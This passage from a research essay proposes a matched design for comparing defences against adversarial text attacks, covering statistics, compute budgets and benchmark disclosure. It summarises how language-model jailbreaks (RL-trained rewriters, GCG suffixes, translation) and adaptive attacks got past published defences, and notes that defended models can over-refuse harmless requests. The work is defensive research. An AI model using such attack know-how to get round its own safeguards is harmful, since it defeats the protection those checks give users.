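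In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to make augmentation less dependent on one attack. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on its successful rewrites. This lowered Llama's score across five held-out attacks by 43.2%, where the score combines how often the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. They report that an otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise in this way.

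The gains in *CHASE* still seem to depend on how closely the test attack resembles the training attack. They were largest under PAP, TAP and AutoDAN, which produce readable prompts, as the training attacker did. Translating requests into less common languages worked better against the defended model than against the original model on one of the two datasets, where the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. GCG failed completely, but the test used ready-made suffixes and did not run the attack against the defended model. The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its conversation quality score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

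Related work studies prompt injection, where the harmful instructions are in a document or email that the model reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran one attack during training and tested with three others. This cut attack success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with an earlier defence trained on fixed templates. Training with a search that adapts to the model can therefore help against other searches, as it did for the detectors of machine-written text. However, some of the test attacks are similar to the training attack, since they also refine their text repeatedly.

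*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that the training attack hardly mattered for its defence, which learns which of a model's attention heads to use and how strongly to scale them. Versions trained only on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks or GCG suffixes rejected an average of 96.4%, 98.3% and 97.2% of attacks respectively, compared with 96.6% for a version trained on all three. The version trained on plain requests had seen no jailbreaks, so its result can't come from knowledge of the test attacks. An average could hide a weakness to one attack, but with a rejection rate this high, any such weakness would have to be small or confined to a small part of the test.

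## How to run a matched comparison

None of the experiments so far gave augmentation and perturbation-based training the same information about the test attack, the same computation and the same tuning effort. A small team could run a matched comparison with existing methods. The design below uses text classification, where an attack's word list is easy to separate from its search. TextFooler is the attack that some developers know in advance.

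### A defence of each kind at every information level

| What the developer knows | Augmentation | Perturbation-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random swaps from an independent synonym list | Plain embedding perturbation, as in FreeLB |
| The constraints | The same swaps, within the attack's limits | Perturbation of only as many words as the attack may change, never function words |
| The substitution list | Random swaps from the attacker's list, within the limits | Perturbation within the region that the attacker's synonyms span, as in ASCC |
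| The whole attack | Examples from the attack itself, made afresh every epoch | The same perturbation, with its settings tuned against the attack |

Each row compares the two methods with equal information, and each column shows how much the information helps one method. Most published comparisons compare the bottom-left cell with the top-right one, so they mix the effect of the method with the effect of the information. A first run could leave out the constraints row, which probably matters least.

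A thesaurus that none of the attacks uses would be a better independent list than the one in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which overlapped with the attacker's list and probably contained worse synonyms. The team should have people check a sample of the thesaurus's entries, and should report what share of the attacker's swaps it contains.

ASCC suits the substitution-list row better than DNE because DNE uses averaging at test time, which is itself a defence that the augmented model doesn't have.

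In the whole-attack row, the two developers have equal access to TextFooler, but augmentation gets far more information from it than tuning does. The design keeps this difference because it comes from the methods themselves. A hybrid such as MixAT, which perturbs finished attack examples, would need its own column.

Chat models are harder to fit into the grid because a paraphrase attack has no word list. The nearest equivalent may be the set of rewording techniques in the attack's instructions. A developer could fill the substitution-list row by applying those techniques at random, without querying the model.

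### Matching data, computation and tuning

Every defence starts from the same pretrained model and the same labelled texts. The comparison also needs an undefended model trained on repeated copies of the original texts for as many steps as the augmented models. Without it, a gain from longer training looks like a gain from the altered texts.

Equal epochs don't mean equal computation. A convenient unit is the forward pass, one run of the model on one text. If computing gradients costs twice as much as a forward pass, ordinary training costs 3 units per text per epoch. FreeLB with $K$ gradient steps costs $3K$. Offline augmentation needs $Q$ queries to attack each text once, and then trains on two versions of it. Over $E$ epochs, the costs per text are

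$$C_P = 3KE, \qquad C_A = Q + 6E$$

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler averaged 317 queries per AG News text against undefended BERT. Three epochs of offline augmentation would therefore take 335 units of compute per text, while three epochs of three-step FreeLB would take 27. FreeLB could run for 37 epochs on 335 units. If augmentation attacks every text afresh in each epoch, it takes 969 units, enough for about 108 epochs of FreeLB.

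A fairer rule gives every method the same maximum budget and lets its developer choose between more epochs, more gradient steps and more altered texts, or stop early. That way, nobody has to fine-tune for 108 epochs just to use up the budget. Results at several maximums, say 30, 300 and 1,000 units, would show whether the ranking depends on the budget. The team should also report hours on the same hardware, because the formula doesn't count the extra networks that an attack runs to check similarity.

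Tuning needs an attack of its own, just as it needs its own data. TextAttack's interchangeable parts make the following assignment possible:

| Use | Word list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack (TextFooler), also a test | Counter-fitted vectors | TextFooler's word ranking |
| Tuning | WordNet | PWWS's word ranking |
| Test with a new search | Counter-fitted vectors | Particle swarm, from PSO |
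| Test with a new list | HowNet | TextFooler's word ranking |
| Test with both new (PSO) | HowNet | Particle swarm |

Developers in the top three rows of the grid tune against PWWS on development texts. In the whole-attack row, both developers tune against TextFooler. Every developer gets the same number of trials, perhaps 20 settings, because in many papers researchers tuned their own method and left its rivals at their defaults. Even in the top row, developers learn something about word swaps in general by tuning against PWWS, but they get the same information for both methods. The choice of tuning attack can still favour one method, as FreeLB's norm limit showed, and a second tuning attack would show whether it did.

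### Running the test attacks

All four test attacks are run again on every trained model, because examples reused from another model mostly target that model's weak points. The attacks use the same limits on similarity and changed words, so they differ only in their synonym list and search method. HowNet and the counter-fitted vectors will share some synonym pairs. Deleting these pairs from the HowNet list makes it entirely new but weakens the attack somewhat.

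In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was once the strongest available. They also warn against adding near-copies of one attack, and give the example of two image attacks that differ only in whether the search begins with a random step.

Query limits can distort the comparison between searches. The limit of 50 queries per word in Li and colleagues' benchmark is enough for a greedy search to try every substitute for every word once. In their preliminary runs, genetic and particle swarm attacks did poorly within that limit. A defence could then seem to resist a new search that had only run out of queries. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the attack's budget to confirm that its success rate doesn't rise. The team should do this on a defended model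 too, because attacks take longer there.

None of the four test attacks uses gradients, so gradient masking can't affect them. Adding a gradient-based attack would still be useful. It should normally beat attacks that don't use gradients, and if one of those does better, Carlini and colleagues treat that as strong evidence of masking.

The meaning audit covers each word list separately, since HowNet's and TextFooler's swaps may reverse different numbers of labels. It uses the groups of about 400 texts described earlier, including small edits that reverse the label.

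Clean accuracy goes in the same table as accuracy under attack. For chat models, the equivalent of clean accuracy is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn that developers may train a system to recognise the features of a jailbreak and refuse the prompt even when the request inside it is benign. Three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one, and this kind of refusal is one possible reason. Plain harmless questions wouldn't expose it, so the test set should include harmless requests rewritten by the same attacks.

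### How many test inputs and training runs

Both models in a comparison face attacks on the same original texts, so the analysis can be paired. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice. It counts only the texts on which one model is right and the other wrong, since texts that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked texts, only the augmented model is right on 110 and only the perturbation-trained model on 190. The perturbation-trained model leads by 8 points, and the test statistic is

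$$\chi^2 = \frac{(190-110)^2}{190+110} = 21.3$$

Two equally good models would produce so uneven a split about four times in a million.

The number of texts to test depends on the smallest difference worth finding. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference $d$ that a paired test is likely to detect, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ the share on which the two models disagree:

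$$d = (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{7.85\,p}{d^2}$$

The 1.960 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%.

| Texts on which the models disagree | Texts needed for a 5-point difference | Texts needed for a 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 70 |
| 30% | 940 | 105 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 175 |

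If two models scored 40% and 45% and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of texts, so the last row is close to a worst case. Models that share a base model and training data should disagree less. A reasonable first guess is 30%, and a pilot on development texts gives a better estimate. Card and colleagues found that agreement between models on a question-answering leaderboard's validation data predicted their agreement on its test data almost perfectly.

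If two models' results differ on 30% of items, the smallest detectable difference in their scores is about 5 points with the 1,000 texts in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but about 24 points with the 40 requests in *MIXAT*. Small test sets also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 test items, a true gap of 2 points and results that differ on 10% of items. The experiment would detect the gap only a quarter of the time, and the gaps that reached significance would average 1.9 times the true size. With 2,000 items, it would detect the gap nearly 80% of the time.

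Measuring the seen-attack advantage takes about twice as many texts as measuring a single lead, because the advantage is one lead minus another. If the two leads vary independently, the 30% row becomes 1,880 texts for 5 points and 210 for 15. McNemar's test doesn't apply to this difference, so the team can draw many random samples of the texts with replacement, recompute the advantage for each sample and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

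Four information levels and four test attacks make sixteen comparisons. If no real difference existed and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the 5% threshold 56% of the time. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before the experiment starts. Dividing the threshold by sixteen also works, but raises the number of texts needed from 940 to about 1,730.

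More texts can't compensate for too few training runs. A paired test on two trained models supports a conclusion about those two models, and a claim about training methods has to allow for the random seed as well. Si and colleagues' four undefended copies of BERT had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points under PWWS on SST-2. For RoBERTa on IMDB it was about 6.5 points. If $s$ is that standard deviation, each method needs roughly

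$$S \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85\, s^2}{d^2}$$

training runs. To detect a 5-point difference, that means 4 runs with the less variable setup and 27 with the more variable one. For a 15-point difference, 3 runs are enough even with the more variable setup. Both standard deviations come from only four runs, and the formula is optimistic for such small numbers, so five seeds per method is a sensible minimum. With a setup as variable as RoBERTa on IMDB, the team should either train far more models or give up on small differences.

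The test is practical for small classifiers. Testing eight defences and one undefended model, with five seeds each, against four attacks on 1,000 texts requires 180,000 attack runs. If each run uses 400 queries and the classifier processes 1,000 short texts per second, the test would take about 20 hours. Particle swarm searches would add to that time, and the estimate excludes training the models to the matched budget.

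### Reading a table of results

The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the accuracy of augmentation, then that of perturbation-based training, both averaged over five seeds. The 95% interval for each difference in accuracy is ±4.5 points, and the meaning audit found no difference between the models.

| What both developers knew | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Augmentation's lead | Under PSO | Augmentation's lead |
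|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9 / 94.5 | 36 / 44 | −8 | 37 / 45 | −8 |
| TextFooler's list | 93.6 / 93.4 | 52 / 54 | −2 | 41 / 47 | −6 |
| All of TextFooler | 93.2 / 94.0 | 63 / 55 | +8 | 43 / 49 | −6 |

Each pair of robustness scores permits one conclusion:

- Nothing known, TextFooler: perturbation-based training resists TextFooler better when neither developer has prepared for it.
- Nothing known, PSO: it also resists PSO better. Both attacks swap words, so this says nothing about typos or paraphrases.
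- List known, TextFooler: the experiment found no clear winner. The true lead could lie anywhere from −6.5 to +2.5 points, so it would be wrong to call the methods equal.
- List known, PSO: after both developers have used TextFooler's list, perturbation-based training is still better against words from another list.
- Whole attack known, TextFooler: a developer who expects exactly this attack, and can run it, should choose augmentation.
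- Whole attack known, PSO: that choice costs about 6 points if the attacker uses PSO instead.

The clean accuracies differ by at most 0.8 points within a row, which could explain about half a point of any lead.

A conventional paper would have compared augmentation by a developer who knew all of TextFooler with perturbation-based training by a developer who knew nothing about it, and reported that augmentation led by 19 points, 63% to 44%. With equal information the lead is 8 points, so 11 of the 19 came from telling only one developer about the test. Knowing the attack raised augmentation's score by 27 points under TextFooler but only 6 under PSO, so most of the benefit was specific to the known attack.

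The remaining two test attacks can show which part of TextFooler mattered. These are augmentation's leads, again constructed, when both developers knew the whole attack:

| Word list in the test | TextFooler's search | Particle swarm search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | +8 | +6 |
| HowNet | −5 | −6 |

Augmentation's lead in this comparison depended on access to the test attack's word list. Changing the list moves the lead by 12 or 13 points and reverses the ranking, while changing the search moves it by 1 or 2 points, well within the uncertainty.

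### Attacks adapted to each defence

The main objection to this design is that a fixed set of held-out attacks still makes defences look more robust than they are. A real attacker can study a defence and build an attack for it, whereas PSO was not designed to beat either of these models. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence for this view in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, but they often reused attacks that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025)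 bypassed twelve language-model defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

In the 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the defence might fail, and built the simplest attack that would exploit that weakness. One defence kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then caused large jumps in the output, which made gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. Other defences had several components, but an attacker needed to defeat only one or two of them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

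They also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could no longer find good adversarial examples. The papers proposing these combinations had claimed that they were stronger.

Adaptive attacks are therefore the right test of whether a defence is secure, but they are less suited to ranking two training methods. If one person breaks the augmented model in a day and another fails to break the other model in a week, the result depends on the people as well as the models. A held-out attack is the same for both models, so a change in their ranking can be traced to the attack's word list or search method. But a determined attacker may do much better than the held-out attack. Fomin likewise treats held-out datasets and adaptive attacks as complementary tests.

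The objection does expose a bias in the design. For a model trained on TextFooler's swaps, a new word list is already a crude adaptive attack, because it targets the model's obvious weakness of having learned particular words. The grid has no equivalent attack for perturbation-based training, so its held-out tests may favor that method. One way to make the tests more even is to add an attack that prioritizes synonyms farther from the original word in embedding space than the training covered.

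After the grid is complete, the team could give groups of outside attackers the best model from each column, along with its training code and parameters. Each group should spend equal time on both models, with half the groups starting on each. The team then reports each model's lowest accuracy under any group's attack beside its held-out scores, as an estimate of security, not as another entry in the ranking.

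### What benchmarks ask developers to disclose

Existing benchmarks control some of what developers may know, but none of the four below clearly requires them to list the attacks they used in training and tuning.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation for every input, since these often defeat standard attacks without being more robust. They also rerun the evaluation themselves, mark entries that used extra training data, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that new defences don't overfit to the standard test.

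The example entry in Croce and colleagues' software documentation has fields for extra data, architecture, perturbation limit, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but none for the training attack or the attacks used in tuning. This omission matters less for this ranking than it would for text, because the training and test limits are meant to match. But two of the four attacks in the standard test are variants of projected gradient descent, the usual training attack for images, so many of the ranked models were probably trained using information about the test attacks as well as the limits.

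For chat models, *HarmBench* divides its 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers may not tune on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. This rule covers requests, not attack methods, so developers can train a model on GCG suffixes and then test it against GCG without breaking the rule.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) accepts new defences through its code repository and flags any that refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. That threshold is very loose, since a model that refused two thirds of them, as R2D2 did on XSTest, would not be flagged.

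Maple and colleagues instead keep their attacks secret, partly to prevent developers from fitting models to them. They score each system on the same 264 prompts with and without an attack. Secrecy makes deliberate tuning difficult, but the attacks represent known techniques from papers, practitioners and community submissions, so a developer may have unknowingly trained on very similar attacks. Outsiders can't measure this overlap.

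The checklist by Carlini and colleagues is advice and not a condition of entry. It recommends reporting clean accuracy and every attack setting, releasing the code and the trained model, and stating what the attacker knows about the defence. A comparison of training methods also needs the reverse, a statement of what the defender knew about the attack. Five entries would cover it, filled in here for the constructed augmented model that knew all of TextFooler:

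| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacks run in training | TextFooler, against the current model in every epoch |
| Attacks run in tuning, including abandoned trials | TextFooler on development texts, 20 settings |
| Overlap with the test attacks' word lists | All of TextFooler's swaps, none of the trimmed HowNet list's |
| Computation per training text | 969 forward passes, including attack queries |
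| Training runs | Five seeds, all reported |
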